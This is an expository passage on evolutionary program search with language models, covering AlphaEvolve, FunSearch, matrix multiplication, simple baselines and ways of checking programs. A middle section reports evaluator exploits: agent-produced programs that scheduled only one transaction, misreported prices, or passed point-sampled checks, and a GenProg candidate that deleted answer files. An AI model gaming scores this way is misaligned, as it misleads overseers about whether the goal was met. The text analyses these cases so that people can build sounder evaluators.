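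If the agent always picked the highest scorers, near-copies of one program would soon fill the store, as they did in Houghton's breeding trials. AlphaEvolve's store draws on two older methods for preventing this. MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by features such as length and keeps the best program in each cell. The other method divides the population into islands that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. Both keep some programs that score worse but work differently.

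### What the model adds to random mutation

Most programs that a language model proposes will run, at least when it has a working program to start from. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) took 36 prompts that had led to a new best program and sent each one to a model ten more times. For the typical prompt, every reply ran and passed the evaluator's checks. The replies almost never reproduced the original program, but the typical reply earned 76 per cent of the original's score. Starting from nothing is harder: in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for 8,000 separate programs for a geometry problem, and only 1,612 were valid.

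The model can make large changes in one step, including replacing a whole algorithm, which STOKE's small changes almost never achieved. It can also use methods from its training text, such as a standard optimisation routine that random edits would be unlikely to produce.

The drawback is that each call to the model is slow. When candidates can be scored quickly, an ordinary local search may try millions of them in the time one call takes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which the mathematician Terence Tao co-wrote, describes how AlphaEvolve addresses this. The model writes a program that searches for a mathematical object, rather than one that produces it directly. The evaluator gives this program a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and scores the program by the result. One call to the model can then start a fast search through millions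 of objects. Early in a run, the programs that do best tend to search broadly, while later ones make fine adjustments to an already good solution.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch was the first well-known system of this kind, and its best-known result concerns cap sets. The points in this problem have n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are either all equal or all different. A cap set is a set that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one. In eight dimensions there are 3^8, or 6,561, points to choose from.

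For this problem, Romera-Paredes and colleagues used a fixed skeleton that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that does not complete a line with two points already in the set. The language model wrote only the short function that assigns the priorities. Because the skeleton checks each point before adding it, every priority function that runs produces a valid cap set. The score is the number of points in that set, so even a small improvement to the function can raise it.

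Taking the points in counting order gives 256 points, the ones that contain no 2. Any point with a 2 is left out because it completes a line with two earlier points, one with each 2 replaced by 0 and the other with each 2 replaced by 1. The largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496 points. FunSearch found a priority function that gives one with 512.

This result can be checked without trusting the model. A set of 512 points contains 130,816 pairs, each pair determines the third point on its line, and a computer can quickly confirm that none of these third points is in the set. FunSearch did not show that 512 is the maximum in eight dimensions. It also raised the known lower bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow, to about 2.220^n.

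FunSearch worked on a single Python function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of replies from a small model. AlphaEvolve can change whole files of several hundred lines in any language, uses stronger models, and typically needs thousands of replies.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's most publicised result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) using 48 multiplications. The school method uses 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2×2 matrices that uses seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method to the blocks and then within each block takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, one more than AlphaEvolve's method.

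Saving one multiplication in 49 is a small gain, but it compounds when the method multiplies larger matrices block by block. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, five levels of blocks reduce the count from 49^5, or 282 million, to 48^5, or 255 million. These counts exclude additions, which also affect whether the method is faster in practice.

Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that searches numerically for multiplication methods, and AlphaEvolve improved that program through 15 successive changes rather than writing the method itself. The score combined the lowest number of multiplications the program reached with the share of random starts that reached it, so a change that made the program more reliable earned credit even before the number fell. The changes included adding random noise and a penalty that pushed the method's coefficients towards whole and half numbers. The evaluator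 rounded the coefficients to such numbers before checking the method, so the final result is exact.

Novikov and colleagues claimed the first method for multiplying 4×4 matrices that uses fewer than 49 multiplications, works for complex numbers, and does not require a × b to equal b × a. AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system built for this problem, had already reached 47, but only in arithmetic with two numbers, where 1 + 1 = 0. Other methods with fewer than 49 do require a × b to equal b × a. That fails when a and b are blocks of a larger matrix, so these methods cannot be repeated on larger matrices.

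Even this claim to be first is uncertain. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, mention in a footnote that a similar result had already been announced. They found a change of coordinates that turns AlphaEvolve's method, which uses complex numbers, into one with only rational coefficients, still with 48 multiplications. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) then gave a version that loses less accuracy to rounding. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* still listed 48 as the fewest multiplications known for complex and rational numbers, and 47 as an unsolved problem.

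### Success rate and uses

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. The researchers chose the problems, and many of the matched results may already be the best possible. The improvements vary in size. A lower bound for a quantity that compares the sums and differences of a set of numbers rose from 1.1446 to 1.1584. An upper bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

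*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* extended the test to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve again rediscovered the best known result in most cases and improved several, but it sometimes did poorly when the score could not be raised in small steps. For one problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, it found a general construction. Another Google system, Deep Think, then proved that the construction works, and a third, AlphaProof, put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

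Tao and his co-authors accept that traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements, but point out that AlphaEvolve can work on many problems at once without close expert supervision of each. They usually needed no more than a few hours to prepare a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that other specialists working with AlphaEvolve spent many months adjusting their goals and scores as the results revealed constraints they had not thought to state.

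Novikov and colleagues reported in an update for Google DeepMind that by May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its TPU chips. They also credited it with cutting unnecessary writes in Google's Spanner database by 20 per cent and errors in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its models, and FM Logistic used it to make its routes 10.4 per cent more efficient. These are Google's own figures, and most compare the new program with the one it replaced. They don't show how well a simpler search would have done with the same evaluator.

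### What the changes consist of

To study the search itself, Pelleriti and colleagues collected 121 runs covering four evolutionary coding agents, five language models and 16 tasks. The runs contained 10,672 different programs. A language model sorted every edit into one or more of nine types, and its labels largely agreed with a person's on a sample of 200.

The most common type of edit was adjusting numerical constants. The edits most likely to raise the score were rarer and changed more of the program. Edits that made the code more efficient or changed its overall structure had about 1.5 times the usual odds of raising the score. Edits that brought in an outside library had 3.6 times the usual odds, but this estimate is based on only 104 edits, and the model labelled this type least reliably.

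The agents also repeated themselves. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines of code added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five rounds before. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. The pattern resembles Wolfram's local searches, where many accepted mutations undid earlier ones, although a repeated line need not mean a repeated idea, since two different algorithms can use the same line. A model that is shown only a few past programs has no complete record of what the search has already discarded.

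Since so many edits adjust constants, Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much an ordinary tuning method could do alone. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems, left each program's structure unchanged, and spent 24 evaluations tuning its constants. The score rose for 22 programs, stayed the same for eight and fell for six. They compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program from the full run, and 13 did at least as well. In the most extreme case, the full run had reached a score of 0.521, and tuning one of its intermediate programs raised the score to 0.886.

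This suggests that much of the later work in these runs was tuning that a method using less compute could have done. The language model may still have been necessary, because it wrote the programs that the tuning started from. It would be sensible to use the model to look for new structures and a numerical method to tune the constants. These results cover only mathematical problems. For the programming tasks, there is a separate doubt about the scores, because some programs that improved on the public tests lost rating on hidden ones.

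### Simpler ways to use the same model

A language model can also search without evolution by writing many programs independently, from which a person keeps the best. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this method on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. They also tested showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran, regardless of their scores. They compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve, a publicly available evolutionary coding agent, and gave each of the three a budget of $20 per problem.

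| Method | Matched or beat ShinkaEvolve | Matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent programs | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Programs written after seeing earlier ones | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| ShinkaEvolve | – | 3 of 9 |

ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck may have affected its results. The comparison with AlphaEvolve is still notable, because AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice in its prompts. *CodeEvolve* (2025) provides similar evidence, since its openly available agent matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

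Gideoni and colleagues also found that the prompt can matter as much as the method. One of the nine problems is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The agent reached its published result in all three runs with ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt, which contains expert hints, but in one of three with a prompt that only described the task. A new system can therefore look better than an old one because its designers wrote a more helpful prompt.

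Changing the program space had an even larger effect. For an inequality about how concentrated a function and its frequencies can be, AlphaEvolve lowered the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. All the methods that Gideoni and colleagues tried also reached 0.3521. They then restated the problem by hand so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, a much larger gain.

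### Which agent wins depends on the budget

Comparisons between agents often use only one run of each. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) made 40 independent runs of 200 rounds for each of three agents on five tasks, all with the same language model. They used these runs to calculate the expected best score for any number of runs and rounds. The table shows scores for two of the tasks, with higher scores being better. The Cloudcast task is to plan low-cost data transfers, and the Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that no three form a very small triangle.

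| Agent | Cloudcast, 1 run | Cloudcast, best of 40 | Heilbronn, 1 run | Heilbronn, best of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 | 2.955 | 3.523 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 | 2.931 | 3.388 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 | 3.039 | 3.498 |

On Cloudcast, EvoX is the worst choice for a single run and the best for forty. An agent whose runs vary widely can be poor on average and still produce the best single result. The size of this reversal is doubtful, because the October paper by the same group found that EvoX's top Cloudcast program had misreported its costs. On Heilbronn, where the evaluator accepted no invalid programs, EvoX also overtakes AdaEvolve with more runs, but by a smaller margin.

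The best way to divide a fixed number of proposals among runs also varies. On a third task, with about 800 proposals in total, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 rounds, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 rounds. This is the same restart problem as in local search, and Oved and colleagues know of no way to predict the best division without trying several.

Proposals also differ in how much computation they take. Language models process text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and users pay by the token. In Oved and colleagues' October comparison, one proposal from an evolutionary agent took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, because the prompt contains the current program and several stored ones. An independent program took 4,000 to 6,000, because its prompt needs only the task description. Giving both methods the same number of proposals therefore gives the evolutionary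 agent about six times the computation.

With equal tokens, evolution led independent programs by no more than 5 per cent in 11 of the 15 combinations of agent and task, and fell slightly behind in one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it led by 23 to 28 per cent. Switching from equal proposals to equal tokens only lowered evolution's average lead from 9 per cent to 7 per cent. The largest correction came from the audit, which removed a fivefold lead on a scheduling task where the winning program had skipped most of the work.

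The lead also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of GPT-5 mini, evolution won by an average of 30 per cent on three of the tasks, and by more than 50 per cent on Cloudcast. The main comparison ended at a budget where independent sampling had almost stopped improving but evolution had not, so a larger budget would probably have widened the gap.

### Where the results hold up

A lead of a few per cent can decide whether a result sets a record. In the circle problem, EvoX averaged 2.6141 with one run and 2.6360 with the best of forty. These scores differ by less than 1 per cent, but the record before AlphaEvolve, 2.634, lies between them.

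The simple methods also don't reproduce all the results. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres that touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions without overlapping. With $20, ShinkaEvolve reached 402, and both of the simple methods of Gideoni and colleagues reached 438. The budgets were probably too unequal to show whether evolution caused the difference. But the arrangement of 593 spheres is valid however the search found it, as are the 512-point cap set and the algorithm that uses 48 multiplications. Since 2025, AlphaEvolve has also found new lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before certain patterns become unavoidable.

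A language model may propose better changes if it can experiment first. In most systems it has to propose a change without running anything. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write and run its own experiments before submitting a program for scoring. In tests on packing items into bins and scheduling jobs in a workshop, it had a better average result than both OpenEvolve and an otherwise identical version that could not experiment. This was true with all three language models tested, including on problems that the search had never seen.

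Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have matched a few of AlphaEvolve's results without an evolutionary loop. The independent programs in Gideoni and colleagues' test came from one such model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and equalled or slightly beat AlphaEvolve on two of the nine problems. One was the inequality about functions and their frequencies, and the other was to arrange points to minimize the ratio of the largest distance between any two to the smallest. The model's training data ended before AlphaEvolve's results appeared, so it could not have copied them. It still needed many attempts and an evaluator to pick the best, and the programs it wrote could run their own searches.

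The test did not include the cap set or the 4×4 matrices. Repeating it on those problems with a newer model would prove little, because the model may have read the published solutions. Finding a way to multiply 4×4 complex matrices with 47 multiplications would be better evidence, since nobody has published one.

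## Checking that the program meets the goal and not only the score

In one task that Oved and colleagues gave to three evolutionary coding agents, a program had to schedule 100 transactions to finish as early as possible. The evaluator ran each program on three such workloads and scored it as 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan), where the makespan is the time that the schedules take. EvoX's best program scheduled all 300 transactions with a makespan of 227 and scored 4,386. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload, so its makespan was 46 and it scored 21,277, more than four times as much as any other agent's best program.

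The evaluator in effect checked only that no transaction appeared twice, not that every transaction appeared. OpenEvolve's best program used the same gap less obviously. It dropped about 45 transactions from one workload and completed the other two. Its score of 4,973 looks like an ordinary improvement on 4,386. Both programs are evaluator exploits, meaning they earn a high score through a gap in the evaluator without meeting the goal.

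### Why more search finds more exploits

AdaEvolve found the one-transaction schedule in two of its 40 runs. If each run has a 5 per cent chance of finding it, the chance of finding it at least once is 14 per cent in three runs and 87 per cent in 40. A single find makes this exploit the final result, because it outscores every legitimate program.

Exploits can also inflate averages. AdaEvolve's runs averaged 4,766, the highest of the three agents. If both exploits scored about 21,277, the other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, below the averages of EvoX (4,255) and OpenEvolve (4,229).

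Selection also spreads an exploit within a run, because the agent keeps showing the model the highest-scoring programs. Oved and colleagues found in their October follow-up that the top 69 distinct programs in the worst run all used the exploit, and that more than a third of the candidates had the exploit's score.

An exploit can be far easier to find than a real solution. Suppose an evaluator for cellular automata has a limit of 10,000 steps but stores only 5,000 cells on each side of the start and treats everything beyond them as white. If 001 gives red and every other entry gives white, a single red cell moves one place left at each step. It would never die on an endless row, but here it passes the edge and the evaluator records a lifetime of about 5,000 steps, while Wolfram's local searches reached 723 at most. This rule and its mirror image are each one point mutation from the null rule,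 so a random mutation of the null rule produces one of them once in 26 tries on average. Storing as many cells on each side as the step limit prevents this exploit, because no pattern can then cross the edge in time.

### Gaps in the evaluator

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of programs that scored well without meeting the goal. Several concern GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by mutating them and favouring those that pass more tests. In one experiment, the tests for a sorting program checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another, the evaluator compared each program's output with files that held the correct answers. One candidate deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave every candidate a perfect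 score. A more careful test would have caught the empty list, but preventing the deletion requires keeping the evaluator's data where candidates can't change it.

Mathematical evaluators can have subtler gaps. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that AlphaEvolve exploited evaluators that replaced a condition on a whole function, such as being positive everywhere, with a check at separate points. For example, the function 1 − 3 sin²(10πx) passes a check at every multiple of 0.1, where it equals 1, but it equals −2 halfway between them. A finer grid doesn't fix this, because the search can find a function that oscillates faster. A sound check also needs a limit on how steep the function is. If the slope never exceeds L in size and the points are a distance h apart, the function can fall at most L × h/2 below its value at the nearest point, so values above L × h/2 at every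 point prove that it is positive throughout. In the example, the slope reaches about 94, so the values at the points would have to exceed 4.7. They are only 1, so the function fails.

The cases in Lehman and colleagues' collection are a selection from 90 submissions, so they don't show how often exploits occur. The October audit by Oved and colleagues gives some idea, at least for five tasks:

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
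|---|---|---|
| Scheduling requests to a language model | Serving 2 per cent of the requests | 22 of 120 |
| Transaction scheduling | Leaving transactions out | 3 of 120 |
| Planning data transfers | Sending no data | 2 of 113 |
| Planning data transfers | Misreporting the price | 2 of 113 |
| Packing circles | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Placing points in a triangle | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

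In the two geometry tasks, the evaluator checks the finished arrangement itself. But a clean set of runs is weaker evidence of a sound evaluator than it may seem. When the same group repeated the scheduling task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning programs they checked placed every transaction, even though the evaluator still had the gap.

### Overfitting to the visible tests

A score can also overstate how good a program is even when the evaluator marks every test correctly. Suppose many programs are equally good, but luck on the visible tests shifts each score by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest-scoring of 10 programs will then appear about 1.5 points better than it is, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 3.2 points better. This is a simple form of overfitting, in which a search selects programs that do well on the particular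 tests for reasons that don't carry over to other inputs.

Pelleriti and colleagues measured the effect on problems from AtCoder's programming contests, where the organisers rank entries on private tests. They rescored programs that the agents had selected by public score, this time using the private tests. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's final program had a better public score than its starting program but a private rating 1,610 points lower. OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the same problem but lost 1,995 on another. On a third problem, three of the four agents ended below their starting point. There were too few runs to show that any agent overfits less than the others.

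If an apparent gain were due only to luck, it would disappear on the private tests. A large loss there suggests either that the changes suited the program to the public tests at the expense of other inputs or that the program failed completely on some of those inputs, but the ratings don't show which.

### Depending on accidental conditions

Even a program that handles new inputs correctly may depend on something that stayed the same throughout the search. The best-known example is an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in 1996. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment, which used a chip whose cells a computer can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 cells and no clock. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set the cells and their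 connections. The evaluator loaded it onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and gave a higher score when the average output voltages for the two tones were further apart.

After 5,000 generations, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly. It needed only 32 of the cells, including some with no connected path to the output. The search had run on the physical chip, so it could use effects that the chip's designers had not intended anyone to use.

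The circuit's temperature had varied by about 10 °C during the search, and the circuit worked throughout that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output became unsteady for one of the tones. Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7 per cent, and 100 more generations of search in the new place restored perfect performance. In later work, the circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same type.

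As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Likewise, if a program has to be fast on several kinds of processor, the evaluator should time it on all of them.

### Four grades of checking

For example, the goal might be to compute the average of two whole numbers, rounded down, on a processor with 32-bit registers and no negative numbers. A search returns a program that adds the two numbers and shifts the sum one bit to the right, which halves it. The program is wrong whenever the sum exceeds 4,294,967,295, because the register then loses the carry.

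**Hidden tests** are inputs that the search did not use. If they come from the full range of numbers, this program fails almost at once, because about half of all pairs overflow. But it passes every test if the visible and hidden tests both use numbers below 1,000. When a program passes 1,000 random hidden tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on less than about 0.3 per cent of inputs drawn in the same way, but we learn little about other inputs. The tests also stop being hidden once someone uses their results to choose between programs.

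Testing a program on new inputs can't reveal a gap in the evaluator if the same evaluator scores the results. The one-transaction schedule would score just as well on hidden workloads. In the data-transfer task, running a program again reproduced its false price, because the evaluator calculated the price from data the program supplied. Oved and colleagues caught the error only by comparing that data with the real network.

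**Tests generated to break the program** use extreme values, empty inputs and unusual combinations, chosen by a person or a second search. For the averaging program, an obvious test is to average the largest number with itself. The answer should be 4,294,967,295, but the program returns 2,147,483,647. Such tests can find failures too rare for random inputs to reveal, but a program that passes them may still have a fault that nobody thought to look for.

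**Exhaustive checking of small inputs** covers every case in its range. But trying all 65,536 pairs of numbers from 0 to 255 finds nothing wrong with the averaging program, because none of the sums comes near the limit of a 32-bit register. Shrinking the registers to 8 bits as well exposes the error, because 255 + 255 then overflows to 254 and the program returns 127 instead of 255. Checking all the 32-bit pairs would take about 585 years at a billion a second, so extending a result from small registers to large ones requires a separate argument.

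**Formal proof** supplies an argument that covers every input. A correct program uses two operations on bits: AND, which gives 1 where both numbers have a 1, and XOR, which gives 1 where exactly one of them does. It computes

(a AND b) + (a XOR b)/2, with the division rounded down

At each bit position, two 1s contribute twice as much to the sum as a single 1, so a + b = 2 × (a AND b) + (a XOR b). Halving both sides and rounding down gives the program's formula. No step can overflow, because the result never exceeds the larger of a and b. A proof checker such as Lean can verify this argument.

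A valid proof may not show that a program meets its goal, because it establishes only the statement it proves. For example, even if someone proved that AdaEvolve's scheduler never lists a transaction twice, the program would still be useless. Likewise, a proof that treats Thompson's chip as ideal logic gates would leave out the physical effects that his circuit depended on.

### Turning each counterexample into a test

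A counterexample, an input on which the program fails, can also improve the search. The solver method described earlier, which adds each counterexample to the tests and then looks for another program, is a form of counterexample-guided search. Here it finds the averaging program for 4-bit registers, which hold numbers from 0 to 15, starting from the single test that 2 and 4 should give 3:

| Candidate | Counterexample | Candidate's answer | Correct answer |
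|---|---|---|---|
| a + 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (a + b)/2 | 14 and 14 | 6 | 14 |
| a/2 + b/2 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (a AND b) + (a XOR b)/2 | None | – | – |

Every division rounds down. Each candidate passes all the tests collected before it, so every counterexample is new. The loop must therefore end, since there are only 256 possible pairs, and here four tests were enough to find a program that is correct on all 256. The final program is guaranteed to be correct only if the checker finds a counterexample whenever one exists. With a weaker checker, the loop ends when the checker fails to find a counterexample, even if the program is still wrong.

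People follow a similar loop when they repair an evaluator, and it can take several rounds. Lehman and colleagues tell how Charles Ofria wanted to stop mutations from making self-copying programs copy faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed those that copied faster than their parents. Copying still sped up, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test's fixed inputs and stop copying there. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. The programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by chance. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates in the main environment and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

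### Rice's theorem

Under Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour meets a given goal, unless every program meets the goal or none does. "Behaviour" here means which outputs a program gives for which inputs. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which are easy to check.

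The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program computes averages correctly. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, discards the result, and then computes the average correctly. The new program is correct if P stops, and never returns an answer if P runs forever. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether P stops, which no program can do in every case.

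The theorem means that any sound checker must sometimes fail to give an answer, but it still allows proofs about particular programs, such as the short one for the averaging program. A search can discard every program it can't prove correct, which loses some good ones, or it can restrict the program space. Programs without loops that run on fixed-size registers always stop and have finitely many possible inputs, so checking them is possible in principle, though it may take too long.

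### Answers that can be checked directly

Often people need only an answer that the program produces, so the program doesn't have to be correct in general. A computer can then check the answer without examining the program. Rice's theorem doesn't limit this check, because the program's behavior on other inputs doesn't matter.

AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices is an answer of this kind. The check works the same way for Strassen's 2×2 method, where it fits in a few lines. Call the matrices a and b, and number their entries by row and column. The top right entry of the product should be

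a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂

Strassen's method obtains it by adding two of its seven products:

a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

Multiplying out the brackets gives a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel and leave the correct entry. This identity holds for all numbers, so no test matrices are needed.

For 4×4 matrices, each of the product's 16 entries could contain any of the 256 products of an entry of a with an entry of b. The check therefore compares 4,096 coefficients with their correct values, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. Mathematicians call this table of coefficients the matrix-multiplication tensor. AlphaTensor searched for ways to break it into as few simple parts as possible (*EPOCH*, 2026), each standing for one multiplication.

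A verifier can check a proof in the same way, whatever system wrote it. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) uses the term "certificate" for a proof that a verifier accepts, and points out that this approach works only in fields with a reliable evaluator. No comparable check can show that a schedule will suit next year's workloads.

Even in mathematics, checking an answer proves only what the check covers. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve on three problems, stresses that the system did not prove theorems but explored constructions that a computer could check. If a program produces a valid construction for every size up to 20, the checks prove 20 separate results, but a claim about all sizes still needs a proof.

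## Why search finds programs that no one designed

Search has beaten expert design on density classification, a task for cellular automata. The goal is a rule table that turns a row of cells all black if most start black, and all white if most start white. An ordinary program can count the cells, but in a cellular automaton each cell sees only a few neighbours and nothing keeps a total, so the table has to bring distant cells into agreement through local changes. *Evolution of Parallel Cellular Machines* (Sipper, 1997) describes designing such rules by hand as extremely arduous.

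### The density classification task

In the standard version, 149 cells form a ring, and each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of three neighbours on either side. The table therefore has 128 entries, which gives 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible tables. The evaluator colours each cell black or white with equal probability, runs the table for at most about 300 steps, and checks whether the whole row has reached the right colour. The table's accuracy is the share of rows it gets right. Many rows start almost evenly split, and in about 13 per cent of all rows one colour leads by a single cell.

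The obvious rule table gives each cell the majority colour of its neighbourhood. Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, measured its accuracy as zero. It fails because solid blocks of both colours form and the borders between them don't move.

Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin designed a far better rule in 1978 to study reliable computation. Under this GKL rule, a white cell turns black only if the first and third cells to its left are both black, and a black cell turns white only if the first and third cells to its right are both white. According to *Simply modified GKL density classifiers that reach consensus faster* (2019), the rule is right on 81.5 per cent of random rows and takes 86 steps on average.

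Search did not beat this rule at first. In *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (1993), the best evolved rule got about 95 per cent of an easier set of rows right, against 98 per cent for GKL. On longer rows the evolved rules did much worse, while GKL's accuracy hardly changed. Three years later, Andre, Bennett and Koza (1996), in *Discovery by Genetic Programming of a Cellular Automata Rule*, reported an evolved rule with an accuracy of 82.326 per cent, higher than any rule then known. Ferreira (2002), in *Gene Expression Programming*, compares it with earlier and later rules, including two that Juillé and Pollack (1998), in *Coevolutionary Learning*, found by evolving the test rows along with the rules:

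| Origin of the rule | Accuracy on 149 cells |
|---|---|
| GKL, designed by hand | 81.5% |
| Davis, by modifying GKL | 81.8% |
| Das, by modifying evolved rules | 82.3% |
| Andre and colleagues, genetic programming | 82.4% |
| Ferreira, a related evolutionary method | 82.5% and 82.6% |
| Juillé and Pollack, coevolution | 85.1% and 86.0% |

The 1996 lead of 0.1 percentage points over the Das rule could be chance. With 100,000 test rows, a common number for this task, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.12 points. The coevolved rules are clearly better, since the best makes about a quarter fewer errors than GKL.

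Wolz and de Oliveira (2008), in *Very effective evolutionary techniques for searching cellular automata rule spaces*, then reported a few thousand rules better than the best one known. Their search relied partly on human insight. De Oliveira, Martins and Fynn explain in *Adaptive Strategies Applied to Evolutionary Search for 2D DCT Cellular Automata Rules* that it favoured tables that stay the same when the two colours are swapped and left is also swapped with right. The hand-designed GKL rule already had this symmetry, which pairs up the 128 entries and so leaves 2^64 tables, or about 1.8 × 10^19.

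### Why no rule is perfect

In 1995 Land and Belew proved that no single rule can classify every row of every length correctly. To see why, suppose a perfect rule existed that used three neighbours on each side. It would have to leave an all-white row white and an all-black row black. Suppose also that one step of the rule increases the number of black cells in some ring. We can cut this ring open, join 13 copies of it end to end, and close the larger ring with a solid block of one colour, just long enough that white cells outnumber black cells by one.

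In one step, each copy gains at least one black cell and the solid block stays as it is. Only the 12 cells closest to the two joins can turn out differently. The gain of at least 13 outweighs any loss there, so black now leads. The rule must then end in black, but the starting row required it to end in white. This contradiction shows that no step of a perfect rule can increase the number of black cells, and swapping the colours shows that none can reduce it. The number would therefore never change, so a mixed row could never become a single colour.

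The proof does not show how accurate an imperfect rule can be on 149 cells. In 2011, de Oliveira and colleagues wrote that the best possible rule was still unknown.

Fukś (1997) found a perfect method by changing the program space. *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* uses two rules in turn, each with only one neighbour on either side. The first, rule 184, moves black cells along the row without changing their number. After half as many steps as there are cells, rule 232, a majority vote among three cells, replaces it and turns the row one colour. The method needs something outside the row to count the steps and switch the rules. *A note on the Density Classification Problem in Two Dimensions* describes another approach, using rules that make random choices and can reach any desired accuracy short of perfection.

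Search therefore beat the designers among single, fixed rules, while a designer did better by asking for something else.

### Designs with foreseeable effects

Wolfram suggests in his Wolfram Institute essay that engineers miss such programs because they look for designs whose consequences they can foresee. A search can also test programs whose consequences no one can foresee.

Wolfram's complete list of two-colour, range-2 tables provides some evidence. Some long-lived patterns, such as one that lasts 151 steps, look as though someone could have designed them to last. The 308-step pattern looks random and then happens to die. No table in the space lasts longer, so a designer who accepted only understandable patterns would have missed the maximum. Wolfram also concludes that the complexity of the long-lived patterns does not depend on the route a search took, because exhaustive search finds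 the same patterns and the space contains no simpler ones with those lifetimes.

The density results fit this explanation less well. GKL takes one sentence to describe, and Andre and colleagues call their rule qualitatively different from all earlier ones, with a more intricate way of carrying information across the row. But Davis and Das improved on GKL by hand, which suggests that part of the advantage comes from trying changes and measuring the result, as people can also do. Because a search doesn't need foresight, it can leave the designers' part of the space, but that doesn't explain why it finds something good outside it.

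### How common complex behaviour is

Wolfram's second point is that complex behaviour is common. In the early 1980s he found that very simple rules, chosen without any purpose, often produce elaborate patterns. A search that changes rules at random will therefore keep finding complex behaviour without building it piece by piece.

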